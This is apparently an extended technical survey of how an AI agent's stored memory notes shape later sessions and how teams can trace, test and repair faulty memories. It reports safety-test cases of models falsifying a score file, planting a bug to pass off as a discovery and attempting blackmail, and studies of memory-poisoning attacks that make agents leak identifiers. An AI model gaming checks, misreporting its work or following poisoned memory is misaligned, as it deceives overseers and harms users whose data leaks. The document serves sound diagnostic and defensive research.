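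*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) describes an experiment that blocks attention from the tokens naming a question's subject to the retrieved text, first in the lowest layer and then in more and more layers, and measures how the model's answers change. In the payments case, a team could block attention to entry 41 from the release request and everything after it, up to a given layer. If the agent still chose to skip the tests when attention was blocked up to layer 10, but no longer did when it was blocked up to layer 20, the model must have picked up the note's advice between those layers.

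Conflicts within trained knowledge also seem to be localized. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) traced them to a few attention heads in the final layers of four models, and found that changing individual heads worked much better than changing whole layers. It tentatively suggests that separate circuits retrieve the competing facts and that the circuit with the strongest signal determines the answer. Mao and colleagues' hub is also in the late layers, but that alone doesn't show that it is part of the same mechanism.

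An attention head may not keep the same role across prompts. Earlier work identified some heads that promote information from the context and others that promote trained knowledge. According to *Memory vs. Context?*, Li and colleagues found in 2025 that these heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict between the two sources changes slightly, so changing one head may not reliably steer a model towards either source. A team that finds a head carrying the payments note's advice should therefore repeat the test with several paraphrases of the note, and with the rest of session 57's context in place, before concluding that the note affects the model's actions through that head.

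## Linking the activations of two sessions

A team with the model's weights can trace why the model wrote "skip" in session 12 and why it left out the payments tests in session 57. Connecting the two traces is harder because the model's activations from session 12 ended with that session, weeks before session 57 began.

### What the note carries across

Let $H_{12}$ be the activations that led the model to write the note, and $H_{57}$ the activations in one forward pass of session 57. Let $m$ be the note as session 57 loaded it, $C$ everything else in the context at that moment, and $\theta$ the weights. Then:

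$$P(H_{57} \mid H_{12}, m, C, \theta) = P(H_{57} \mid m, C, \theta)$$

If we know the note, the rest of the context and the weights, the activations from session 12 don't help us predict those in session 57. Apart from small rounding differences, the model would compute the same activations in session 57 if a developer had typed the same note by hand. Session 12 can therefore affect session 57 only through the note and other lasting changes, such as an edited release script, which becomes part of $C$ when the agent reads it.

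The length of the note limits how much information can cross. A note of $n$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens can take at most $V^n$ forms. With the rest of the context fixed, the mutual information $I$, which measures how much one set of activations reveals about the other, therefore has an upper bound. For a 30-token note and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens:

$$I(H_{12}; H_{57} \mid C) \leq n \log_2 V = 30 \times \log_2 150{,}000 \approx 516 \text{ bits}$$

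That is about 64 bytes. A single activation vector of 8,192 numbers at two bytes each is 16,384 bytes, and a large model computes one such vector per layer for every token. The payments note has perhaps a dozen tokens, which lowers the limit to about 26 bytes, and the real figure is lower still because most sequences of a dozen tokens aren't sensible notes. Even so, a small amount of information can have a large effect, since choosing between "skip them" and "run them" takes only one bit.

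Even text written to describe activations loses some of their content. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes two models, one trained to turn an activation vector into a written explanation and the other to rebuild the vector from that explanation. The pair was scored by the share of variance recovered, where 0 means guessing the average vector and 1 means rebuilding the original exactly. It scored 0.3 to 0.4 after a first stage of training on ordinary summaries, and 0.6 to 0.8 after further training to improve the reconstruction. Each explanation covered a single vector, from one layer at one token, and could run to several paragraphs. A nine-word note about flaky tests presumably preserves much less of what the model computed in session 12.

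### What the later session can't reveal

A team needs only session 57 to study the note's effect. It can remove the note, change its wording or block attention to it without knowing anything about session 12. The diagnostic by Mao and colleagues likewise uses only the read call. But if two different reasons for writing the note would have produced the same words, session 57 is the same in both cases, and only evidence from session 12 can show which reason was the actual one.

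A model's output can also leave out something its activations clearly represent. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, showed this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model far larger than those in most circuit studies. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the words that an activation tends to make the model say, either now or later in the text. For each layer $\ell$, they measure how a small change to the activations $h_{\ell,t}$ at position $t$ would alter the final layer at that position and later ones, and average this over a thousand prompts:

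$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \geq t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last step, which turns final activations into token scores, gives a ranked list of words.

In one experiment, the model copied a sentence about an old painting while following an instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits. Midway through the word "crookedly", the top word in the lens was "orange" across a range of layers. The target concepts almost never appeared without an instruction to think about them. A person who saw only the copied sentence could not have known that the model was also representing fruit.

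The lens can pick up representations that matter even when they make up a small part of the activations. Gurnee and colleagues split the representation of a concept into the part that the lens words could express and the remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. When they used it to swap one concept for another, the new concept reached the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials, against 5% with the remainder. Share of variance is a poor guide to importance, so an explanation that recovers 80% of a vector could still omit the reason for an action.

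Two cases from safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6 come closer to a memory write. In one, the model had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values, and "realistic" at the sentence where it decided to make the edit. In the other, the model failed to find a bug in a codebase and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "fake" before the model had written anything that suggested deception. A later agent that opened the edited score file would have found plausible numbers with no record of how they got there.

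A model may also write a note for reasons that have little to do with any later session. Producing text helps a model compute, because each new token becomes input for the next forward pass. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) measures this role separately from the use of text as memory, and cites work in which meaningless filler tokens could sometimes replace the content of a model's reasoning. The model in session 12 might have written the payments note partly to work out what to do next, and the stored sentence would not show whether it had.

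### Joining the traces at the text

The team can trace each session separately and then connect the traces at the text of the note, which is the only thing the sessions share. This takes four steps.

1. Run the saved prompt and the recorded output of session 12 through the weights that produced them. The model recomputes the activations without choosing any new words.
2. Trace what produced the note's important words. An attribution graph might lead from "skip" back to a phrase in the issue comment, and switching off the features along that path tests whether they mattered.
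3. Do the same for session 57, starting from the test command and tracing back to the words of the note.
4. Match the words. If the trace in session 57 leads to "skip them before release", the relevant trace in session 12 is the one that explains those words, and an explanation of why the model mentioned flakiness answers a different question.

A team can't simply multiply attribution scores from the two graphs. The first graph ends with the probability of a word, the program then picks one word at random according to the probabilities, and the second graph starts from the word it picked. A team that wants a single number should use measured rates instead. Suppose switching off a group of features in session 12 lowers the share of runs that store the advice from 90% to 30%, and the advice raises the skip rate in session 57 by 55 percentage points. Through the note, the features then raise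 the skip rate by $0.60 \times 0.55 = 0.33$, subject to the assumptions behind the earlier calculation for the issue comment. The first rate has to count every note with the same overall meaning, because a model that can't write "skip" may write "leave out".

The nearest published method works within one conversation. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer their insurance will provide a full refund. The claim rests on the customer's health reason, stated five turns earlier, and on an insurance field that a tool returned long before that. The agent had combined the two in an intermediate message. A method that scores all earlier turns in one pass gives the highest score to the turn just before the claim, a cancellation notice that contains nothing about insurance.

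Their program, Tokengeist, repeats the search. It scores every turn before the claim and keeps the top three. It does the same for each of those turns that the agent wrote, for up to eight rounds. A branch ends when it reaches the standing instructions or a user message. When a branch reaches a tool result, the program moves to the agent's request for that tool. It then discards links much weaker than the strongest one at the same turn.

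On conversations from TauBench, a set of airline and retail tasks, repeating the search raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87%, averaged over four small open models and two ways of scoring attention. Repeating the search also worked without activations, raising the share from 39.8% to 76.5% with a score based only on similarity of wording. That version was much worse at reconstructing the route, though, scoring 14.7 for correct links, compared with 52.5 and 55.0 for average attention in the two models that Tang and colleagues report in most detail.

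These scores measure agreement with graphs that language models drew. People checked samples and settled a few disputed cases, but the scores don't show that the links match the model's own computation. Tang and colleagues also leave histories that span several sessions to future work, and their rules would end the search too early for the payments note. If the note had loaded with the standing instructions, Tokengeist would treat it as an outside source and stop there. If the agent had opened the note with a file tool, Tokengeist would trace it to the session 57 request to open the file and never reach session 12. A version for agent memory would need an additional rule that leads from a stored entry to the call that wrote it, and a lineage record provides that link.

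Other work shows why one graph can't cover both sessions. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) average a model's activations over each turn and train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network similar to a transcoder, to split the average into features. They applied this to a 14-turn conversation in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model went from refusing a request to producing repetitive nonsense. Even after pruning, the graph had about 1,300 nodes, and they picked out a chain by hand. The chain ran from features for safety disclaimers and nuclear weapons in earlier turns, through a feature for attempts to override safety rules, to one for repetitive text.

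The strength of each link in that graph depends on the derivative of a later turn's activations with respect to an earlier turn's. This derivative exists because attention connects all 14 turns in a single context. No attention or gradient connects sessions 12 and 57, so the calculation stops at the saved file.

The same method could still help in session 57, where the team needs to know which of several notes the agent used. In another test, Der and colleagues wrote 12 paragraphs of standing instructions and asked eight questions, each calling for a particular paragraph. The relevant paragraph's share of the attribution rose every time, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points compared with a neutral question. One paragraph, about the assistant's identity, had a share of about 20% even with the neutral question. A large share alone therefore doesn't show that a note mattered, so the team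 should compare the payments note's share in the release session with its share when the developer asks for something unrelated.

Comparing activations directly between the two sessions is a poor way to link them. The same words produce similar activations wherever they came from, so a hand-typed copy of the note would match as well as the original. A note that did have an effect may also match badly, because activations depend on the preceding text. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model the same passage after two different questions. When the question was which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared in the lens at three points in the passage. When the model only had to supply the next word, it supplied an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the lens.

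Similar features in two calls also don't show that one call influenced the other. When Mao and colleagues copied their hub features from a read call into the write call of an unrelated conversation, the most probable next word changed in 185 of 200 cases, compared with 20 when they copied from write to read. Neither conversation had influenced the other, so the features reflect mechanisms the model uses in both kinds of call.

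### What breaks the join

The first step requires the old weights because, as with reruns, a newer model would show only its own behaviour. Tang and colleagues do use one model to analyse another's conversations, and repeated search still works better than a single pass. Such an analysis can show where the information in a note came from, but not what the original model computed. Sessions 12 and 57 may also have used different models. The team can still join them because it traces each session with its own model's features and needs only the words to match.

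Rewriting a note adds a link to the chain. Suppose the cleanup job in session 31 had changed the note to "exclude payments tests from releases". Session 12 never produced the word "exclude", so the trace from session 57 would lead to the cleanup job. The team would have to recompute that job's activations to find out whether "exclude" came from "skip" or from another note the job was reading. If nobody had saved the job's prompt, they couldn't trace the word any further. The memory system in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* avoids this by never updating or deleting a lesson after writing it, which keeps the chain to one link but leaves outdated lessons in the store.

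Replay works best when the team feeds the recorded words back in. With a fixed transcript, numerical noise changed Tang and colleagues' attention-based scores by at most about 0.2 points. When they had models generate new agent turns, most of the original paths disappeared. On TauBench, the complete path survived for 398 of 3,099 claims with a Llama model and for 319 with a Qwen model. A different model had written the original conversations, so rerunning the original model would probably preserve more paths. But one different word early in session 12 can still lead to a different note.

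The recording also has to be complete. Many models write out their reasoning before they reply, and some providers hide or shorten this text. If the log of session 12 lacks the reasoning, the recomputed activations will differ from the originals in the part most likely to explain the note. The log should store token IDs as well as text, because a program can sometimes divide the same sentence into tokens in more than one way.

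The last assumption is that the words mean to the model roughly what they mean to a person. This matters when people interpret the traces and decide which notes are equivalent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in their training objective requires the explanations to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. They kept the text readable by starting from ordinary summaries and penalising departures from normal language. A developer who trains a model to write whatever notes most improve later sessions could run into the same problem. The model might learn that some odd phrase reliably makes later sessions more cautious, although a person would read it as a remark about file names.

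This risk remains hypothetical for agent memory. Even if it occurred, the limit on information would still hold, and removing the note would still reveal its effect. To check for it, the team can replace the payments note with several paraphrases that people consider equivalent. If the original wording changes the skip rate but none of the paraphrases do, the note's plain meaning isn't enough to explain the effect.

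### Storing activations or replaying prompts

The team could avoid the need for old weights by saving the activations when the agent writes the note. For a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, at two bytes per number, one vector per layer takes:

$$80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 = 1{,}310{,}720 \text{ bytes} \approx 1.3 \text{ MB per token}$$

Saving the activations for a session of 100,000 tokens would take 131 GB, about 330,000 times more than the roughly 400 KB needed for its text. Saving them for only the note's dozen tokens would take about 16 MB, but tracing "skip" back to the issue comment also requires the activations for the comment and everything between it and the note.

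Saved prompts are useful only as long as someone has the weights. Llama-3.1-70B has the dimensions in this example, and its weights take about 140 GB at two bytes each. One copy takes about as much space as the activations of a single long session, and lets the team replay every session that used the model. For teams that run open-weight models, keeping the prompts and the weights is better than keeping the activations. A customer of a hosted model can usually save neither the weights nor the activations, and depends on the provider to keep retired models.

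A team could store a smaller record of features. Der and colleagues use up to 128 features per turn at each of four layers, which would take about 2 KB a turn if each feature needs four bytes. Their averages describe the general character of a turn well, and a judge model found the descriptions more complete than those from other methods in 87.9% of comparisons. But averaging removes detail about individual words. Given the descriptions and ten texts, the judge picked the right text 73.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the best set of word-level features. Such records might help a team find suspicious sessions among thousands, but explaining the word "skip" would still take a full replay. They would also limit the team to the features available when the session was recorded, while a saved prompt can be run through better tools later.

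Activations need the same privacy protection as prompts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their explanations of activations could reveal a user's gender or occupation where the context implied it. Deleting the transcript of session 12 but keeping its activations would therefore leave private information in storage.

### When the text is enough

As of October 2026, no known study traces the activations behind a particular memory write, follows the stored text into a separate session, and traces its effects there. Mao et al. trace separate calls but don't follow an individual note from one call to the next. Gurnee et al. and Fraser-Taliente et al. study frontier models, but in the cases they describe, the activations and behaviour come from the same transcript. Outside researchers could attempt the full procedure on smaller models, since Fraser-Taliente et al. released both their training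 code and trained explainers for several open models.

Some papers link behaviour to memory at the level of text. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) presents 1,351 annotated records of agents at work, in which persistent memory is one of the components that can explain a behaviour. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* gives a clear example from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. According to a rule in the agent's memory, a task was complete once an object was next to a lit lamp, although the run that the rule came from contradicted it. The agent followed the rule and failed a task that it could complete without memory.

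Text-level tracing is enough here. A developer can see the false rule, compare it with the run it came from, and confirm its effect by removing it. Activations might show why the model drew the wrong lesson, but the developer doesn't need to know that to correct one rule.

Suppose that in session 12 the payments tests had just failed because of a change the agent had made, and the issue comment complained that the tests were flaky. The model could have saved the note because it believed the comment, or because skipping the tests would hide its own mistake. The note would have the same wording and the same effect on session 57 in both cases. Rerunning session 12 without the comment might not show which reason was correct, because a model hiding its mistake might also save the note only when the comment gave it an excuse. The reason affects what the team does next, since a model that hides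 its mistakes may also do so in work that doesn't involve memory.

In that case the team has reason to examine the activations from session 12. If the lens shows words such as "hiding" while the model writes the note, the team can suppress those representations and count how often the model still writes it. A similar intervention changed behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed representations linked to recognising a test, such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

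Finding no such words wouldn't clear the model, because the lens covers only single-token concepts, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised behaviour might bypass the representations it detects. The method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produces explanations that could suggest concepts longer than one token, but these explanations can also contain false details, so they would need the same kind of test. If nobody has kept the model's weights, the team can't run any of these tests, even with complete logs.

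## Deciding between a fault in memory and a fault in the model

A team that discovers the skipped payments tests can easily repair the wrong thing. If it decides that the model is careless about testing, it might retrain the model or, if it uses a hosted one, rewrite the standing instructions or switch models. None of these changes removes the payments note from the store, so the agent still reads it before the next release. If the team deletes the note instead, but the model tends to skip slow tests whenever a developer is in a hurry, the agent will still skip the tests.

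Ahad and colleagues illustrate the first mistake with an imagined company whose agents put customer identifiers in board reports. The company retrains the model, but the problem returns a reporting cycle later because a harmful document is still in memory, so the company retrains again. They write that field data show 31 organisations in this loop, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the same 31 as companies that were poisoning the memories of AI assistants, so the loop remains hypothetical.

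A fault in memory can be mistaken for a fault in the model because memory can change an agent's behaviour a great deal. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. After it accumulated memories of past work, its refusals of harmful instructions fell by 45% and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Someone who saw only the later behaviour might conclude that training had failed to make the model safe.

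### Two models, with and without the note

The usual counterfactual run changes the memory and keeps the model. A crossed test varies each while holding the other fixed. The team reruns session 57 with the original model and a second one, giving each model a store with the note and a store without it. The skip rates in the table are invented and show four possible results.

| Where the fault lies | Original model, note | Original model, no note | Second model, note | Second model, no note |
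|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 70% | 15% | 65% | 10% |
| Model | 70% | 65% | 15% | 10% |
| Both, in combination | 70% | 15% | 20% | 10% |
| Both, separately | 70% | 40% | 40% | 10% |

In the first row, the note adds 55 percentage points whichever model reads it, and changing the model removes only 5, so the team should repair the memory. In the second row, the note adds 5 points and changing the model removes 55, so deleting the note would achieve little.

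In the third row, the note has a large effect only on the original model. Either repair prevents most of the skips, but deleting the note leaves a model that may follow the next bad note just as readily. In the fourth row, the note and the model's own tendency each add 30 points, so the team has to fix both.

The interaction is the note's effect on one model minus its effect on the other. It is $0.55 - 0.10 = 0.45$ in the third row and zero in the first. With 20 runs in each of the four groups, the approximate 95% interval is 0.11 to 0.79 for the third row and −0.35 to 0.35 for the first. Eighty runs are enough to show that the note matters, but not to rule out a moderate difference between the models. Narrowing the first row's interval to 10 percentage points either way would take about 250 runs per group.

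If the second model comes from the same developer as the first, the two may share a habit of skipping slow tests, and all four rates would then be high. That result would rule out the note as the cause, but it wouldn't show whether the cause was a shared habit or a problem in the standing instructions or the request. If the agent opens notes with a file tool, the second model may never open this one. It would then seem to resist bad advice it hadn't read, so the team should check the log of reads in each run.

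Ahad and colleagues made a similar comparison with five open models. An attacker's document in a memory shared by three agents led them to include customer or patient identifiers in reports that should have left them out. Across 65 such documents, the share of outputs containing an identifier rose by an average of 51 percentage points with Mistral-7B and 69 with gpt-oss-20b, with the other three models in between. The researchers kept only documents that affected gpt-oss-20b, so its figure is probably somewhat high. The large effects on all five models still resemble the first row of the table.

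They excluded five other documents because gpt-oss-20b included the identifier just as often without them. Those cases resemble the second row, at least for that model. A team that found one of these documents in its store would have had an obvious reason to suspect it, but deleting it would not have made the model include the identifier less often.

Wrong answers to factual questions can also come from both the memory and the model. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put a user's mistaken belief before a question and compared the answers with those to the question alone. All three models tested were less accurate with the belief present. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and the share of its answers that agreed with the mistaken belief rose from 24.3% to 52.3%. The memory therefore accounts for 28 points of the 52.3%. The model gave the other 24.3%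 without seeing the belief, so correcting the memory wouldn't prevent those answers.

### Why an attribution method blamed the model 64 times

Ahad and colleagues also tested whether existing methods could find the cause from the logs. They tested three methods on 64 failures caused by a harmful document. The methods come from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Who&When benchmark. One method gives a language model the whole log at once, and another goes through it step by step. The third has the model choose the half of the log that contains the mistake, then repeats this on that half until one step is left.

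| Method | Verdicts on 64 failures that memory caused |
|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 32 "memory", 32 "model" |
| Step by step | 64 "memory_ambiguous" |
| Repeated halving | 64 "model misalignment" |

The last row is the paper's main result. Ahad and colleagues call the method in that row "log-counterfactual", although halving a log involves no rerun and no change to the memory.

These methods were originally designed to identify the agent and the step responsible for a failure. A memory store is not an agent, so the original methods would identify whichever agent acted on the bad entry. Ahad and colleagues must have adapted them, since two of the three returned verdicts that mention memory. The paper doesn't list each method's possible outputs, so it's unclear whether the halving method could have returned "memory". If it couldn't, 64 wrong verdicts were inevitable.

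Another problem is that memory caused every failure in the set of cases, so a method that always answered "memory" would have scored 100% without examining anything. The first method's even split is what coin tosses would give on average. To test whether a method can distinguish the two causes, researchers would need to include failures caused by the model.

The statistical comparison doesn't help much. Ahad and colleagues report a probability of about $5 \times 10^{-22}$ that a method normally right 53.5% of the time would give 64 wrong answers in a row. But 53.5% is the best score on a different task, naming the responsible agent in the original benchmark. The 64 failures also came from one experimental setup, so they are not independent trials.

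The scoring counts "memory_ambiguous" as an error because an organisation that receives this verdict is expected to retrain the model anyway. A careful team might instead take it as a reason to test the memory. The results show that these methods shouldn't decide between memory and model on their own, but they don't establish how often attribution methods in general make this mistake.

### Whether a model audit can tell the causes apart

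Ahad and colleagues argue that the error is unavoidable. Their theorem is that any sequence of logs from an agent whose memory contains a harmful document could also have come from an agent with clean memory and a misaligned model. They conclude that no audit of the model can distinguish the two cases, whether it uses red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), analysis of activations or retraining.

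Their appendix defines the log of session $t$ as:

$$L^t = \big(R_i^t,\ O_i^t,\ \hat{O}^t,\ \text{filter verdicts}\big)$$

Here $R_i^t$ is the text that agent $i$ retrieved from memory, $O_i^t$ is its output, and $\hat{O}^t$ is the combined report. The proof compares the logs of agents that read the harmful document with logs from a hypothetical second case. In that case, harmless filler that would rank equally in a search replaces the document, and the model has been trained to break the rule at the same rate. According to the proof, the two sets of logs would have the same distribution.

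But the definition includes the retrieved text, so the two sets of logs aren't identical. The first contains the harmful document and the second contains filler. The proof mentions this difference but discounts it on the grounds that no field in the log distinguishes the two texts. An auditor who reads $R_i^t$ can still see which text was retrieved, even if nothing marks it as harmful.

The proof also has a technical gap. Its conclusion that the filler's search rank would stay the same is based on the filler's embedding having the same length as the document's. But rank depends on how close an embedding is to the query's, and two embeddings of the same length can point in quite different directions.

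The claim about red-teaming fails for another reason. If the auditor tests both models with empty memories, only the misaligned one still includes the identifiers. This is the "no note" half of the crossed test. If a team's model behaves well in such an audit but keeps breaking a rule in use, the team has some evidence that the fault lies in the model's memory, tools or standing instructions.

A weaker version of the theorem does hold. If the logs contain only outputs, a misaligned model could match any rate of bad behaviour that a bad entry produces. An auditor who also sees the full prompt can rule out entries that never reached the context, but can't tell from the prompt whether an entry that did reach it had any effect. In the table of skip rates, the first column is the only one that ordinary logs from session 57's model with the note in its store can estimate. That column is 70% in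 every row, so those logs can't distinguish the rows. This is an example of the general limit on passive logs, which an auditor can get around by changing the memory or the model.

The agent's reasoning can hint at whether a memory is at fault. In 59 of the 65 cases with gpt-oss-20b, the reasoning cited the harmful document as the authority for including the identifier, which would have been a good reason to test that document first. In the other six, the agent included the identifier without mentioning the document, so an entry may be at fault even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

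### Removing entries until the harm stops

Ahad and colleagues' own method, Counterfactual Composition Testing, first repeats the session three times and continues only if the violation occurs in at least two of the runs. It then removes the entry that agents retrieve most often and repeats the session three more times. If the violation now occurs in fewer than two runs, the method identifies that entry as the cause. Otherwise it puts the entry back and tries the next one.

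The method found the harmful document in 21 of the 25 scenarios that had one. Ahad and colleagues leave out one scenario in which the violation didn't recur in the reruns, which gives a true-positive rate of 21 out of 24, or 87.5%. The method raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios.

These figures come from the sixth run. Between runs, the researchers repeated some sessions more often and replaced one borderline document, and they reported the first run that met all three of their targets. The method found the document in 76% to 84% of all 25 scenarios in earlier runs and in 84% in the final run. Two of the earlier runs had one false alarm each. The scenarios reuse eight documents, so they are not fully independent. Even if all 24 were, the 95% interval for the rate of finding the document would run from about 69% to 96%, and the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about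 19%.

The false-alarm test may also have been easy. The method stops if the first three runs contain no violation, so a harmless scenario in which the agents behave well can't produce a false alarm. A violation that comes from the model is a harder test, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 14 scenarios included one.

Three runs per entry would be too few for the payments bug. Removing an irrelevant entry leaves the skip rate at 70%, and the chance that fewer than two of three runs contain a skip is:

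$$0.30^3 + 3 \times 0.70 \times 0.30^2 = 0.216$$

The method would therefore wrongly identify each irrelevant entry it tried as the cause about 22% of the time. If the payments note were third on the list, the method would have about a 39% chance of wrongly stopping at one of the first two entries and only about a 58% chance of finding the note. It suits violations that occur in nearly every run, but needs larger batches for less regular behaviour.

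The method returns "none" if no removal stops the violation. The model may be at fault, but duplicate entries may also be masking one another. In the three misses, which involved reports on health records, gpt-oss-20b kept producing patient identifiers after the researchers removed the document. Ahad and colleagues attribute this both to the model and to clinical vocabulary in earlier outputs that the agents had saved. Rerunning those sessions with an empty store, and with a second model, would help separate the two explanations.

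### Looking for memory use in the tool calls

Reruns take time, so a team might instead try to recognise a memory fault from the order of the agent's actions. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) studied attacks that planted a harmful rule in an agent's memory that later made the agent send information to an outsider. The relevant pattern is a call to a memory-reading tool followed by a call that sends an email or shares a document.

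This pattern appeared in all 289 successful attacks in which the agent could get the planted information only by calling a memory tool. Those attacks cover only 87 different scenarios, and Leong notes that no single experiment was large enough to show that exceptions are rarer than one in ten. Still, the pattern is almost logically necessary, because an agent can't send to an address it hasn't yet read.

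The pattern depends on the architecture. Many systems search the store and insert the results into the context automatically, so the agent makes no memory call. With GPT-4.1, Leong found the pattern in 39 of 39 successful attacks when the agent fetched memories through a tool, and in none of 57 when the system inserted text automatically. Claude Code does both, so the log would show a read of the payments note only if Claude had to open a file to see it. A team can make automatic retrieval visible in the log by recording it as a separate event, which existing monitoring standards for agents allow.

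An earlier version of Leong's paper recommended the pattern as a first filter for attacks, but the current version withdraws that advice because harmless work produces the same pattern. For example, an agent that looks up a colleague's address to write to them also reads memory before sending. Across 13 models, between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions contained the pattern. If one session in a hundred were an attack, at most 3.85% of the flagged sessions would be attacks. Some models that never completed the attack still showed the pattern every time.

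If every memory read goes through a logged tool, and session 57 contains no read before the test command, the note's text can't have influenced that command directly. A logged read is much weaker evidence that the note did influence the command, because an agent may read an entry that gives it nothing new, and the log would look the same as if the entry had been essential. In one of Leong's experiments, the agent already had the planted information in its context and still fetched it from memory in all 108 trials where the store contained it.

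### When the model gives memory the wrong weight

Some failures are partly due to the memory and partly due to the model. Suppose the payments note had contained only "payments integration tests are flaky", and the agent had skipped the tests because of it. Deleting the note would have prevented the skip, so the note was a cause. But the note was true, and a better model would have rerun the failing tests.

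*Memadapter* (2026) tested memories that were both accurate and highly relevant, taken from three benchmarks of memory misuse. Adding them lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%. Of the answers that had been right without memory, 19.4% became wrong, and all of these wrong answers followed the memory. The sample may have been small, since the percentages are consistent with as few as 25 questions per benchmark. The results show that a correct entry can mislead a model, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the benchmarks were designed to expose such errors.

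Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MEMCALIB*, measured errors in both directions. Their test set has 1,500 questions about health, coding and general matters, each with blocks of memory that contain several separate claims. Every claim has a correct level of influence. The model should ignore it (level 0), let it support a limited part of the answer (1), or let it control an important conclusion (2). A judge model reads the answer and rates the level at which the model actually used each claim. For claim $k$, with correct level $\ell_k$ and actual level $\hat{\ell}_k$, the totals for over-use and under-use are:

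$$O = \sum_k \max(\hat{\ell}_k - \ell_k,\ 0) \qquad\qquad U = \sum_k \max(\ell_k - \hat{\ell}_k,\ 0)$$

The remark that the tests are flaky is true and probably belongs at level 1, since it might justify rerunning a failed test. An agent that skipped the tests because of the remark would be using it at level 2, which adds one to $O$.

| Model | Every claim at the right level | At least one over-used | At least one under-used |
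|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.4% | 53.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18.0% | 68.3% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.3% | 50.2% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 12.2% | 80.2% | 31.1% |

Most models gave memory too much weight more often than too little, while Qwen3-8B did the opposite. A difference like this could produce the third row of the crossed test, where one model follows a note that another mostly disregards. Cao and colleagues ran the models without extended reasoning and deliberately added irrelevant claims, so the error rates may be lower in practice. A person who checked 150 of the judge's ratings agreed with 96.7% of them. But both rated the text of the answer, and a model might have written the same sentence without the memory. Rerunning the model without the claim would show whether the claim had any influence.

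Under-use needs a different test, because removing an entry that the agent ignored changes nothing. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) uses the example of an assistant that has heard about a user's pollen allergy and still recommends a picnic in an open field. The first step is to give the model the part of the old conversation that mentions the allergy. If the answer improves, the search was at fault and needs repair. If it doesn't, the next step is to state the allergy outright. If the answer improves then, the model had failed to extract the fact from the conversation, which better notes might fix. If the answer still doesn't improve, the model had the fact and didn't act on it, which points to a fault in the model.

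Retraining a model that relies on memory too much can make it rely on memory too little, and the reverse. Cao and colleagues trained three models with several common methods, and each method reduced one of these errors but increased the other on at least one model. Their own method reduced both on all three. It removes claims from the memory, measures how the probability of each word in the answer changes, and focuses training on the words that the claims affected. With Qwen3-8B, the share of answers that used every claim correctly rose from 15.3% to 67.9%. The training and test questions were built the same way, but the method also scored best on a separate benchmark. A team that responded to the payments bug by simply training its agent to distrust notes might prevent the next skipped test, but the agent might then ignore a note against calling the production database directly.

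## Repairing the memory and checking the result

Once the diagnostic tests point to the payments note, the team can check the diagnosis by changing the note and any copies of it. Suppose the log lists a nightly project summary as a copy. If the diagnosis is right, changing both texts should make the agent skip its software tests less often without affecting its other work. If the agent keeps skipping them, the team has missed a cause, and if its other work gets worse, the team has removed too much.

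A large change makes a poor test. Emptying the whole store would also remove the note, but it wouldn't show that the note was responsible. The team should change only what the diagnosis names, and keep the change reversible until the checks are done:

1. Hide the suspected entry from the agent without deleting it.
2. Find its descendant entries and hide those with no other source.
3. Correct the files and open conversations it has already altered.
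4. Rerun the failing task and a set of unrelated tasks.
5. Delete or rewrite the hidden entries.

### Hiding the note

When memories are stored as a folder of note files, hiding one can be as simple as moving it somewhere the agent can't read. Some databases have a built-in way to hide entries. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Kumiho, a system that never alters old versions of a memory and uses movable tags to mark the active one. Ordinary searches skip the retired versions, but an auditor can still request them.

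Hiding the entries also lets the team restore them. If the skip rate falls when the team hides them and rises again when it restores them, a coincidence such as a model update is unlikely to explain the change.

MeClear, the method that samples combinations of entries, hides entries for a single request without changing the store. Yang and colleagues chose this because the same entry can harm one task and help another. For example, the payments note is bad advice for a release but useful to a developer wondering why a test keeps failing at random.

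MeClear's recovery rate was 82.3%, compared with about 44% when the researchers asked a model, Qwen3.5-Plus, which entries to hide. In 36.5% of cases, MeClear restored the right answer but hid harmless entries along with the false ones. Deleting all the hidden entries in those cases would have removed good material from every later session.

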